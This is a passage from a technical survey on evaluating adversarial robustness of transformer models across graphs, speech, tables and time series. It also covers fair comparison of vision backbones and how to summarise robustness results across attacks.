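Foth and colleagues used four datasets. CLUSTER has artificial graphs with six groups of nodes, and the model assigns every node to its group, given one labeled node per group. In Reddit Threads, the model classifies threads by whether they are discussions. The other two, politifact and gossipcop, contain trees of retweets, which the model classifies as real or fake news. On the first two datasets, the attacker adds or removes links. On the news datasets, the attacker adds real users from other trees as extra retweeters, and the result must still be a tree.

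They compared nine attacks of five types: the adaptive attack, a single random change, a random search with as many model evaluations as the adaptive attack, attacks transferred from a graph convolutional network (GCN, a standard message-passing model), and attacks transferred from other graph transformers. For each model and limit, they reported the lowest accuracy under any attack.

On the news datasets, changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. The average gossipcop tree has 58 nodes and so 57 links, which makes 2% about one added retweet.

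Graph transformers were not consistently more or less robust than message-passing networks. On CLUSTER, they kept higher accuracy at small attack limits, but their clean accuracy was also higher. On Reddit Threads, all the models declined similarly. On the news datasets, the GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. Foth and colleagues do not conclude which kind is more robust after normal training, which seems right, especially as each test used only 50 graphs.

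Their tests of individual relaxations show how much the choice of attack matters. These are the strongest results from any combination of relaxations, next to a random baseline:

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Random baseline | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, CLUSTER, 1% of links | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% |
| GRIT, CLUSTER, 1% | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% |
| SAN, CLUSTER, 1% | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% |
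| Graphormer, gossipcop, 10% | 98.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| SAN, gossipcop, 10% | 98.0% | 87.5% | 89.5% |

The last row calls for caution. Foth and colleagues describe SAN as surprisingly robust on both news datasets, but on gossipcop their gradient attack did no better than random changes. On Reddit Threads, it did worse than perturbed graphs transferred from the GCN. SAN may be robust to added retweeters, but the attack could also have failed because it approximated SAN's eigenvectors poorly.

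Using more relaxations didn't always make the attack stronger. On CLUSTER, the three ways of combining Graphormer's two relaxations reduced accuracy to 46.8%, 50.8% and 52.6%. When Foth and colleagues protected the links of labeled nodes, the strongest combination became the weakest, with accuracy at 68.5%. Evaluators should therefore try several combinations.

Each group in CLUSTER has only one labeled node, so an attacker who rewires that node removes most of the evidence for the correct answer. The protected version also addresses this validity problem. Reddit Threads has a similar problem when the attacker can change up to 80% of the links. Accuracy fell close to zero for most models at that limit, but the links are the dataset's only information, and a thread with 80% of them changed may no longer deserve its label. The news attack is easier to justify as a small change, since one more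 person sharing an article doesn't make it true or false.

Foth and colleagues then used the adaptive attack to adversarially train Graphormer, one of the least robust models, and the GCN. This barely helped the GCN, but it made Graphormer much more robust, well ahead of the adversarially trained GCN on both news datasets. They suggest that attention can learn to discount suspicious nodes, whereas a GCN's fixed averaging can't. The training is slow because most positional encodings have to be recomputed for each altered graph. The result covers only one transformer and one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that the other four architectures would benefit.

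### Earlier graph defenses

Most defenses for graphs predate these attacks and protect message-passing networks. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorized 49 of these defenses in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and attacked seven, which they had selected before running any experiments. Most of the seven were no better or only marginally better than an undefended GCN, and some were worse.

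SVD-GCN fell furthest, to 24% accuracy in one setting and 9% in another. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified (low-rank) version, because the links added by one well-known attack mostly disappear in the simplification. That attack then wastes its budget on links that the defense removes. Gradients don't help much either, since those of the simplification step are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues first worked out which links would survive. They then replaced the simplified version of the attacked graph with

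$$\mathrm{LR}(A)+\delta A\odot W,$$

where $\mathrm{LR}$ is the simplification, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and each entry of $W$ estimates how well a link would survive. This gives usable gradients and steers the attack toward links that get through. The final test ran on the intact defense.

Several other defenses had the same weakness. They filtered out links using a property that separated one attack's links from normal ones, such as joining two dissimilar nodes. An attacker can get around this filter by adding links between similar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defenses. This would be a sensible start for Pro-GAT, the graph version of ProTransformer's robust layer, but even if Pro-GAT passed, it would still need to be tested with an adaptive attack.

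*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested a defense that standardizes the internal representation of a pretrained graph model. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 0.377 to 0.107, but the rate rose to 0.391 when the attacker computed gradients through the standardization.

### Speech

A speech recognizer outputs a transcript, so evaluators use word error rate instead of accuracy. This rate is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the model outputs "turn on the kitchen light now", there are two errors and five words in the correct transcript, so the rate is 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the model inserts enough words.

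The usual limit is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power of the speech}}{\text{power of the added noise}},$$

in decibels. At 20 dB, the noise has a hundredth of the speech's power. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) says that noise is typically hard to notice above 20 to 25 dB. But audibility also depends on pitch. As *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) explains, a tone can mask weaker tones at nearby frequencies, so an attack can hide more noise there.

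*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs speech features instead of adding noise to the recording. The attack converts speech into the internal features of a pretrained speech model, changes them by at most 10% of their overall size, and turns the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio. It uses 50 gradient steps to make the correct transcript less likely, with a penalty that discourages jitter and high-pitched artifacts.

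They built every attack on an undefended Whisper-small, a speech transformer from OpenAI, and then tried the recordings on defended versions. These are some of the word error rates on English audiobooks:

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | AudioPure (cleans the recording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| PGD on the waveform | 61.1% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Muting Whisper (adds a sound that silences the model) | 99.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
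| VMI-FGSM (designed to transfer) | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

Neither defense protects against the feature attack, which makes a different kind of change, although both look nearly perfect against PGD and Muting Whisper. Converting the audio to features and back doesn't explain the errors, because the error rate was only 6.6% when Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that attacks the recognizer. The low figures for the waveform attacks are less informative because these are all transfer attacks. PGD run directly on the defended models might do much better.

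The validity checks are unusually good. Ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs of original and altered recordings to be indistinguishable. When they transcribed the altered recordings, their word error rate was 5.47%, so the original transcripts were clearly still correct.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for white-box attacks on more models. It ran PGD on each recording at 10 to 40 dB. The error rate rose by 53.6 points for the large Whisper model and 31.1 for a large Wav2Vec 2.0, another speech transformer. But Whisper was the most robust model on average under everyday distortions such as background noise and echo, so tests with natural noise can't replace tests with attacks.

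The standard image attacks may not be the strongest for speech. *TransferBreaker* (2026) found that A-PGD, a version of PGD, usually caused more errors than AutoAttack in fine-tuned speech models. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) adds random noise of the same size as the perturbation, which is a useful control for separating the effect of the attack from that of a noisier recording.

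### Tables

A row in a table might describe a loan application or a web address. A small change to one column can make the row impossible, for example by making a salary negative or a monthly payment inconsistent with the size of the loan. An attack has to keep the row valid as well as stay within the perturbation limit.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two pretrained transformers that read up to 10,000 labeled rows as context and classify a new one. The attacker may change only the new row, by a distance of at most 0.5. The three datasets come from *TabularBench* (2024): credit scoring with 28 features and 9 rules, phishing addresses with 63 features and 14 rules, and intensive-care patients with 186 features and 31 rules.

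The attack, from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), has two stages. The first is a form of PGD that subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from its objective and repairs the row after every step. The second is a genetic search with three goals: to fool the model, to keep the change small and to obey the rules. These are the results on phishing addresses, including an older transformer and STG, a network without attention:

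| Model | Clean | Gradient stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| STG | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 9.4% | 8.3% |

TabICL ranks as the most robust of the four models when the attack uses gradients alone, and third when the search is added. Even the accuracies in the last column are probably too high for the two pretrained models. The table uses 100 search rounds, and these models' accuracy more than halved when Djilani and colleagues raised the number of rounds from 50 to 200. On the credit data, the full attack left TabPFNv2 with 9.0% accuracy, TabICL with 10.2%, TabTransformer with 5.6% and STG with 52.6%.

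Doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made almost no difference on the credit and phishing data. Either the rules restrict the attacker more than the limit does, or the search can't take advantage of the higher limit. The limit alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the test is.

All these percentages count only rows whose correct answer is "positive", so a model that calls every row positive would score 100% before and after any attack. Djilani and colleagues propose a defense that replaces rows in the context with attacked ones. It raised accuracy on the credit data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, but it could have done so by making the model answer "positive" more often. Reporting accuracy on negative rows would show whether this happened.

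### Time series

Forecasting models predict future values of a series, such as electricity use, from past ones. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit both the share of time steps that the attacker may change and the size of each change. By default, the attacker alters the most recent steps, which affect the forecast most. Apart from these two limits, the attack does not require the altered series to look plausible.

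They set the maximum change to $\epsilon$ times the variance of the series. This is an odd choice because variance has squared units, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement. If electricity use has a standard deviation of 100 kilowatts, its variance is 10,000, and $\epsilon=0.5$ allows changes of up to 5,000 kilowatts. If the same series is written in megawatts, its variance is 0.01, and the limit is 5 kilowatts. A limit of half a standard deviation would be 50 kilowatts in either case.

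The study attacked six pretrained forecasters based on transformers, on eight datasets. It measured the increase in error relative to the error before the attack, so a score of 1 means that the error doubled. These are the ranges over the datasets, for PGD with 300 steps and for SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random directions and keeps those that help:

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
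| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |

SimBA, a black-box attack, did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD, a white-box attack, on all eight datasets. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, so TimeMoE's apparent robustness to PGD is probably due to gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the part of TimeMoE that sends each input to a few of its subnetworks, which may disrupt the gradients.

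TabPFN-TS and Chronos convert values into discrete bins, so the study ran only black-box attacks on them. Even so, SimBA did more damage to TabPFN-TS than to any other model except TimesFM. It did less damage to Chronos, but that doesn't show that Chronos is robust. On TimesFM, SimBA did less than half the damage that PGD did, and it may have fallen just as far short of the possible damage on Chronos. Replacing the binning with a smooth approximation when computing gradients would allow a fairer test.

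### Why the limits have no common unit

An evaluator who tests one defense on all these kinds of data ends up with limits such as these:

| Data | Example of a limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 8/255 | Change to each color value |
| Text | 10% | Words replaced |
| Graphs | 2% | Links added or removed |
| Speech | 20 dB | Ratio of speech power to noise power |
| Tables | 0.5 | Distance between two rows that obey the rules |
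| Time series | 0.5 | Multiple of the series' variance |

Some of these measures of attack size can be converted into others. If an image's color values have a root mean square of 0.5 and an attack changes each of them by 8/255, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 24 dB. But the image attack isn't necessarily as hard to resist as a speech attack at 24 dB, and replacing a word has no signal-to-noise ratio. Liao and colleagues consider it meaningless to match attack sizes exactly even among their speech attacks, because some add noise, some add a sound at the start and one changes features. They required every attack to reach a minimum score for sound quality instead.

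Human perception is a poor common scale for limiting attacks across different kinds of data. Limits set where people begin to notice a change could work for images and speech, but few people could tell by looking whether a table of loan data or a network of retweets had changed. Equally noticeable changes can also give attackers very different amounts of freedom, since a small photograph has thousands of values to adjust and a short sentence has a few words.

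The outcomes differ as well. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points, while word error rate and forecast error have no upper limit. But even if every domain used accuracy, the size of a gain would depend on the limit. Here are invented accuracies for one defense:

| Data and limit | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 4/255 | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Images, 8/255 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
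| Text, 5% of words | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Text, 20% of words | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

With limits of 4/255 for images and 5% for text, the defense seems to help five times as much on images as on text. At 8/255 and 20%, the same defense seems to help more on text. There is no correct way to match an image limit to a text limit, so neither comparison shows which domain the defense helps more. An evaluator can still say that the defense helped in both domains at the limits tested, since that doesn't require matching them. For word error rate or forecast error, a gain means a lower number. Within one domain, the evaluator can also rank several defenses, as long as they all face equally thorough attacks at the same limit.

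## Comparing backbones fairly

A defended model's robust accuracy depends on its backbone as well as its defense, and the backbone's training alone can shift it by several points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists four adversarially trained copies of ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranges from 36.6% to 44.0%. Singh and colleagues trained the best copy, then raised its accuracy to 48.1% by giving it a different first layer. That is a gain of 4.0 points over their own ViT-S, but comparing the new model with the worst copy would make the gain look like 11.5 points.

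The basic comparison is between the same backbone with and without the defense. If the defense involves extra training, the undefended model should get the same number of extra epochs on the same data. If the defense adds parameters, it helps to test a control model with the same number of extra ordinary parameters. To claim that a defense suits one backbone better than another, an evaluator needs to test both backbones with and without it, which takes four models.

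### What to hold fixed or report

Backbones differ in much more than architecture. These examples from Singh and colleagues give robust accuracy at 4/255:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | ViT: 39.2% with 22 million, 47.2% with 39 million, 50.0% with 87 million |
| Pretraining | ViT-S: 31.8% starting from random weights, 39.1% starting from an ordinary ImageNet model |
| Training recipe | ViT-S: 39.2% after 50 epochs of adversarial training, 44.0% after 300 |
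| Input resolution | A large ConvNeXt: 56.1% at 224 pixels, 57.3% at 256, without retraining |

Resolution also changes what an $L_2$ limit means. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of color values, so changing every value by the same amount as before doubles the $L_2$ length of the change.

Patch size sets the number of tokens, which quadruples if the patches shrink from 16 pixels wide to 8. It also affects sticker attacks, since a 16-pixel sticker can cover one 16-pixel patch exactly or a quarter of each of four neighboring patches. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) tried both placements on XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions. Its accuracy was 6.7% with aligned stickers and 4.9% with stickers centered where four patches meet.

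Clean accuracy can show that one backbone had a poor training run, but two backbones with the same clean accuracy can still differ in everything else on this list.

### Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Early studies mostly answered yes. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on publicly available ImageNet models, none of them adversarially trained. These are some results at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255:

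| Model | Parameters (millions) | Extra pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 49 | 14 million | 77.6% | 48.1% |
| Distilled DeiT-S/16 (transformer) | 22 | none | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 50 | none | 81.8% | 7.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d (convolutional) | 25 | none | 77.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNet50-swsl (convolutional) | 26 | 940 million | 81.2% | 8.1% |

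ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d have the same clean accuracy but differ by 35 points under attack. They differ in size and pretraining, though neither seems to explain the gap. The distilled DeiT-S is smaller than either ResNet and had no extra pretraining images, while 940 million extra images did not make ResNet50-swsl more robust. Attention alone doesn't explain the gap either, since Swin-S did worse than ResNet50-32x4d.

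The limit is also so small that saving an attacked image would round the changes away, because ordinary image files store colors in steps of 1/255. At a limit of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), no model kept more than 0.1% accuracy. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) also found plain ViTs more robust than convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images.

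In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such studies compared models of different sizes with different training. They trained a 25-million-parameter ResNet-50 and a 22-million-parameter DeiT-S on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, which gave clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. Under adversarial perturbations of size 0.001, the transformer's accuracy was only 4.3 points higher, at 22.1% compared with 17.8%. At 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

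Their DeiT-S has nearly the same architecture as the distilled DeiT-S that scored 43.1% in Shao and colleagues' evaluation. Much of the 21-point difference probably comes from training, because DeiT's designers trained for 300 epochs, used more regularization and, for the distilled version, used a convolutional network as a teacher.

Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially at 4/255:

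| Model | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S (uses GELU) | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

ReLU and GELU are activation functions, applied to each number inside the network. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which can weaken adversarial training, while GELU is smooth. The transformer's nine-point advantage over the ResNet disappeared when the ResNet's ReLU was replaced with GELU, which the transformer already used.

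A patch attack on the normally trained models gave a similar result. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy under the attack to 49.1%.

Shao and colleagues defend their use of public models by arguing that a single training recipe can favor one architecture. Bai and colleagues' experiments support this. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD when trained with the ResNet's recipe, and ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with DeiT's optimizer. Bai and colleagues eventually let each model keep its own optimizer and data augmentation. A fair comparison should therefore put the same effort into tuning each backbone, even if the resulting settings differ.

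### The tie holds for one kind of attack

Croce and Hein tested Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained models on attacks that neither had met in training, using 1,000 images:

| Attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 4/255 (used in training) | 35.6% | 36.7% |
| $L_2$, 2 | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| $L_1$, 75 | 21.7% | 3.1% |
| 16-pixel sticker | 21.4% | 14.5% |

The models are about equal only under the attack used in training. To find out why, Croce and Hein changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design choices taken from transformers, and briefly trained each version adversarially. One step replaced the usual first layers with a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares as a ViT does. This step alone raised accuracy under $L_2$ attacks from 16.7% to 35.4%. The ResNet still had no attention, so much of DeiT-S's advantage may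 come from its patches.

Croce and Hein suggest that a patch stem effectively reduces the number of input dimensions $d$. The $L_2$ norm of a perturbation can be up to $\sqrt d$ times its $L_\infty$ norm, so the two norms are closer when $d$ is smaller, and training against attacks bounded in one should help more against attacks bounded in the other.

Components can also interact. Under $L_\infty$ attacks, switching to GELU alone added 1.5 points and the patch stem alone subtracted 0.7, but together they added 5.3. Testing each change separately would have missed most of the benefit.

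### Changing only the first layers

Singh and colleagues ran the larger controlled study. They trained ViT and ConvNeXt models against $L_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, then tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images under the same attack and under unseen $L_2$ (limit 2) and $L_1$ (limit 75) attacks. Their main change was to replace the patch stem with a convolutional one, a stack of small, overlapping convolutions with normalization and GELU. ViT's new stem has four layers that each halve the image's width and height, so the number of tokens stays the same.

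After 300 epochs, the small ConvNeXt led the small ViT by 4.6 points under $L_\infty$ attacks when both models had patch stems. The lead was only 1.4 points when both had convolutional stems, so most of the apparent difference between the architectures came from the stem.

The effect of the stem varies with the backbone, as these gains in robust accuracy after 50 epochs show:

| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ |
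|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-S | 22 | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 39 | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

The large gains against unseen attacks that Singh and colleagues emphasize nearly disappear in the largest models, and the two larger ViTs got worse under $L_1$ attacks. Each accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.7 points, so the smallest differences could be noise.

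Croce and Hein gained robustness by adding a patch stem, while Singh and colleagues gained it by replacing one with a stack of convolutions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a ResNet's original stem is a single large convolution followed by pooling, which is quite unlike that stack. A fair comparison therefore needs a more precise description than "convolutional stem". Singh and colleagues say it's still an open question why their stem helps so much against unseen attacks.

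They found that neither architecture was consistently more robust. Among their large models with convolutional stems, trained for 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than ViT-B under $L_\infty$ attacks (56.1% vs. 54.7%) but less accurate under $L_2$ attacks (49.1% vs. 56.3%).

### Why poor transfer can look like robustness

Attacks often transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues found that adversarial images generated using convolutional networks rarely fooled vision transformers (ViTs). Images generated using ViTs fooled convolutional networks more often, and attacks transferred well within each family.

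One likely reason is that the two families rely on different image features. Shao and colleagues kept only the high frequencies (fine detail such as edges and speckle) of PGD perturbations with a limit of 0.01, and accuracy was 3.3% for a ResNet-50 and 33.4% for ViT-B/16. When they kept only the low frequencies, accuracy was 59.0% and 55.8% respectively. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly found that attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on ViTs work mainly through low and middle frequencies. A perturbation built on a ResNet therefore consists largely of detail that a ViT makes little use of.

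The choice of source model in a transfer attack can distort a comparison of backbones. Suppose an evaluator builds adversarial images on one ResNet and tests them on another ResNet, which keeps 25% accuracy, and on a ViT, which keeps 70%. The ViT looks much more robust, but images built on another ViT might leave the ResNet with 55% accuracy and the ViT with 20%, reversing the ranking. A white-box attack might reduce both models to zero.

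Adversarial images built on ViTs may also transfer poorly because the attack is weak, rather than because of the models' features. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), an attack that used class predictions from every block of the ViT, instead of only the last, transferred well to other types of model.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood and Mahmood, 2021) combined a transformer with a convolutional network as a defense, because attacks transfer poorly between the two. The combination was very robust to a black-box attacker, but a white-box attack that blended the gradients of both models defeated it. Evaluators should therefore attack every backbone directly. If only transfer attacks are possible, they should craft adversarial images on models from each family and count an input as broken if any of its images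 fools the backbone being tested.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still reach opposite conclusions. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that vision transformers are generally more robust, though EfficientNet, a convolutional network, can be comparable. Its argument is based on which frequencies each model uses, so it is better evidence for the explanation above than for how the models rank under strong attacks.

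The results for medical images conflict too. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) cites studies in which ViTs were more resilient, but those studies used attacks developed for convolutional networks. On photographs of skin disease, *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found that an undefended ViT was less accurate under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. Adversarial training raised the ViT's accuracy from 27.6% to 90.0%, so the ranking of undefended models may be a poor guide to the ranking of defended ones.

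*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) argues that transformers often cope better than convolutional networks with natural distortions but are just as vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The first point matches the results of Bai and colleagues, whose DeiT-S kept a clear lead on unusual and corrupted photographs even after they improved the ResNet's training. But the paper also attributes robust accuracies of 59.8% for ViTs and 16.7% for convolutional networks to adversarial training, when the figures come from Shao and colleagues' models without adversarial training, attacked with a tiny perturbation limit of 0.001.

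Theory hasn't settled whether attention matters for robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that adversarial training with moderate perturbations leaves the attention weights of a simplified two-layer transformer almost uniform, so the model behaves like a linear one. That would make attention nearly irrelevant to robustness. However, Croce and Hein found that adversarial training made the attention heads of a real DeiT-S focus on different parts of the object.

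Newer models have also overtaken the best ones from 2023. Singh and colleagues' best ConvNeXt reached 57.3% on ImageNet, while the later leader, a Swin-L with MeanSparse, has 62.1% under AutoAttack and 78.8% clean accuracy. A transformer leads again, but Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters as that ConvNeXt. On RobustBench, ConvNeXt-L, which is similar in size to Swin-L, is only about one point behind an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse. The 62.1% may also be slightly too high, because MeanSparse's gains on CIFAR disappeared under an adapted attack.

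The causes of robustness are hard to separate in studies of many public models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models against masks, pasted objects and other visible changes. Ten times more training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times more parameters with a 13.4-point lower rate. But the models with more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so the 3.2-point difference partly reflects model size. The attacks had no perturbation limit, so these results cannot be compared with AutoAttack scores.

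### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A paper that compares a defended model only with other robust models leaves readers unable to see how much clean accuracy the defense gives up. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this cost for 186 robust models on RobustBench, by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of the robust one. The answer depends on which ordinary model serves as the baseline. These are the average differences in percentage points:

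| Benchmark | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Matched architecture | Direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

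Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows how far it is from the best accuracy available, but mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with differences in architecture, size and training data. Bunzel also compares each robust model with the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model appeared, which changes the averages by at most 0.12 points. The architecture-matched baseline is the most useful for judging a defense, and the average accuracy loss against it ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points.

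However, 94 of the 184 matched models rely on a proxy, which is a related architecture with a published accuracy. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is assigned the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. With direct matches only, the range narrows to 4.0 to 14.0 points.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high because of an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, and Bunzel places it 20.2 points below its proxy. This implies that the proxy scores 95.3%, which is its accuracy on CIFAR-10. A score of 95.3% on CIFAR-100 would be less than a point below the best ordinary model in the comparison. The gap would be 5.6 points against WideResNet-28-10, which scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

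All 30 ImageNet models count as direct matches, but the term is loose here because Bunzel compares modified architectures with the closest standard one. Training the standard and adversarially trained versions of a model in the same study avoids this problem. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by almost the same amount for both architectures, 10.1 points for the ResNet-50 with ReLU and 10.3 for DeiT-S.

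### How many backbones are enough

No fixed number of backbones is enough, because variety matters as much as quantity. The earlier odds of 13 to 1 from gains on four backbones depend on the backbones being independent. Four independently designed backbones come much closer to meeting this condition than four variants of one pretrained model. Such variants usually share the model's training data, training objective and basic design, so one quirk could explain all four gains.

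Transfer attacks give a rough check of how varied a set of backbones is. Shao and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred well among ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, which suggests these models share many weaknesses. If images built to fool one undefended backbone usually fool another, testing both adds less variety than it appears to. Poor transfer is weaker evidence that backbones differ, because the attack itself may be weak.

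Testing variants of one model is still useful for checking whether a gain depends on size. Singh and colleagues' convolutional stem raised accuracy under $L_1$ attacks by 9.7 points on ViT-S but lowered it on ViT-M and ViT-B. Testing only small models, even a varied set of them, might not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

A reasonable minimum for testing a claim about image transformers in general would be two sizes of a plain ViT, a Swin with attention limited to local windows, an XCiT with built-in convolutions, and an encoder with different pretraining, such as CLIP. If the defense can also work without attention, adding a ConvNeXt would show whether the gain depends on attention. For text, BERT and RoBERTa are similar, so a generative language model would add more variety than a third BERT-style model.

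## Combining the results into one verdict

After filling the grid, the evaluator has dozens of pairs of accuracies and needs to draw one conclusion about the defense. Reasonable ways of combining the same results can favor different defenses, so the plan should specify the method along with the list of cells.

### Three ways to state a gain

Here is a small invented grid. Error means the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, or 100% minus robust accuracy.

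| | Undefended | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Robust accuracy, attack 1 | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Robust accuracy, attack 2 | 70% | 72% | 84% |
| Average gain in robust accuracy | | **11.0 points** | 9.0 points |
| Average relative reduction in error | | 14.4% | **25.6%** |
| Average fall in attack success rate | | 11.6 points | **15.5 points** |

Defense A prevents more errors, but Defense B does better on the other two measures. B does better on relative error because of attack 2, where it removes 14 of the undefended model's 30 errors, or 47%. Removing 14 errors under attack 1 would have been a reduction of only 16%. Averaging percentages therefore gives the most weight to cells where the undefended model did well. If you add up the errors under both attacks before calculating the percentage, A does better again, with a reduction of 18% compared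 with 15% for B.

B leads on attack success rate only because its clean accuracy is lower. If its clean accuracy had been 95%, its accuracy would have fallen by 9.5 points on average.

The gain in robust accuracy, in percentage points, is the best main measure because it shows how many more inputs in every hundred the model predicts correctly under attack. Relative error reduction is useful for showing what share of the remaining failures a defense removes. Readers can calculate all three measures if the paper reports clean and robust accuracy for both models in every cell.

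### Average, worst attack and survivors of every attack

A model usually faces several attacks on the same inputs. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack under three norms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and two of their models show how much the summary matters:

| Attacks used in training | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% | 46.6% | 9.1% |
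| $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 45.2% | 35.5% |

The model trained on one norm has the higher average, but an attacker who can choose the norm will choose $L_1$ and make the model fail on almost every input.

Even the worst single attack can flatter a model, since different attacks may break different inputs. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 inputs correct, 60 survive both when the attacks break the same 40 inputs, but only 20 survive when they overlap as little as possible. In general, if the model gets $c$ inputs right before the attacks and $r_1$ and $r_2$ after each one, the number that survive both is between

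$$\max(0,\ r_1+r_2-c)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(r_1,r_2).$$

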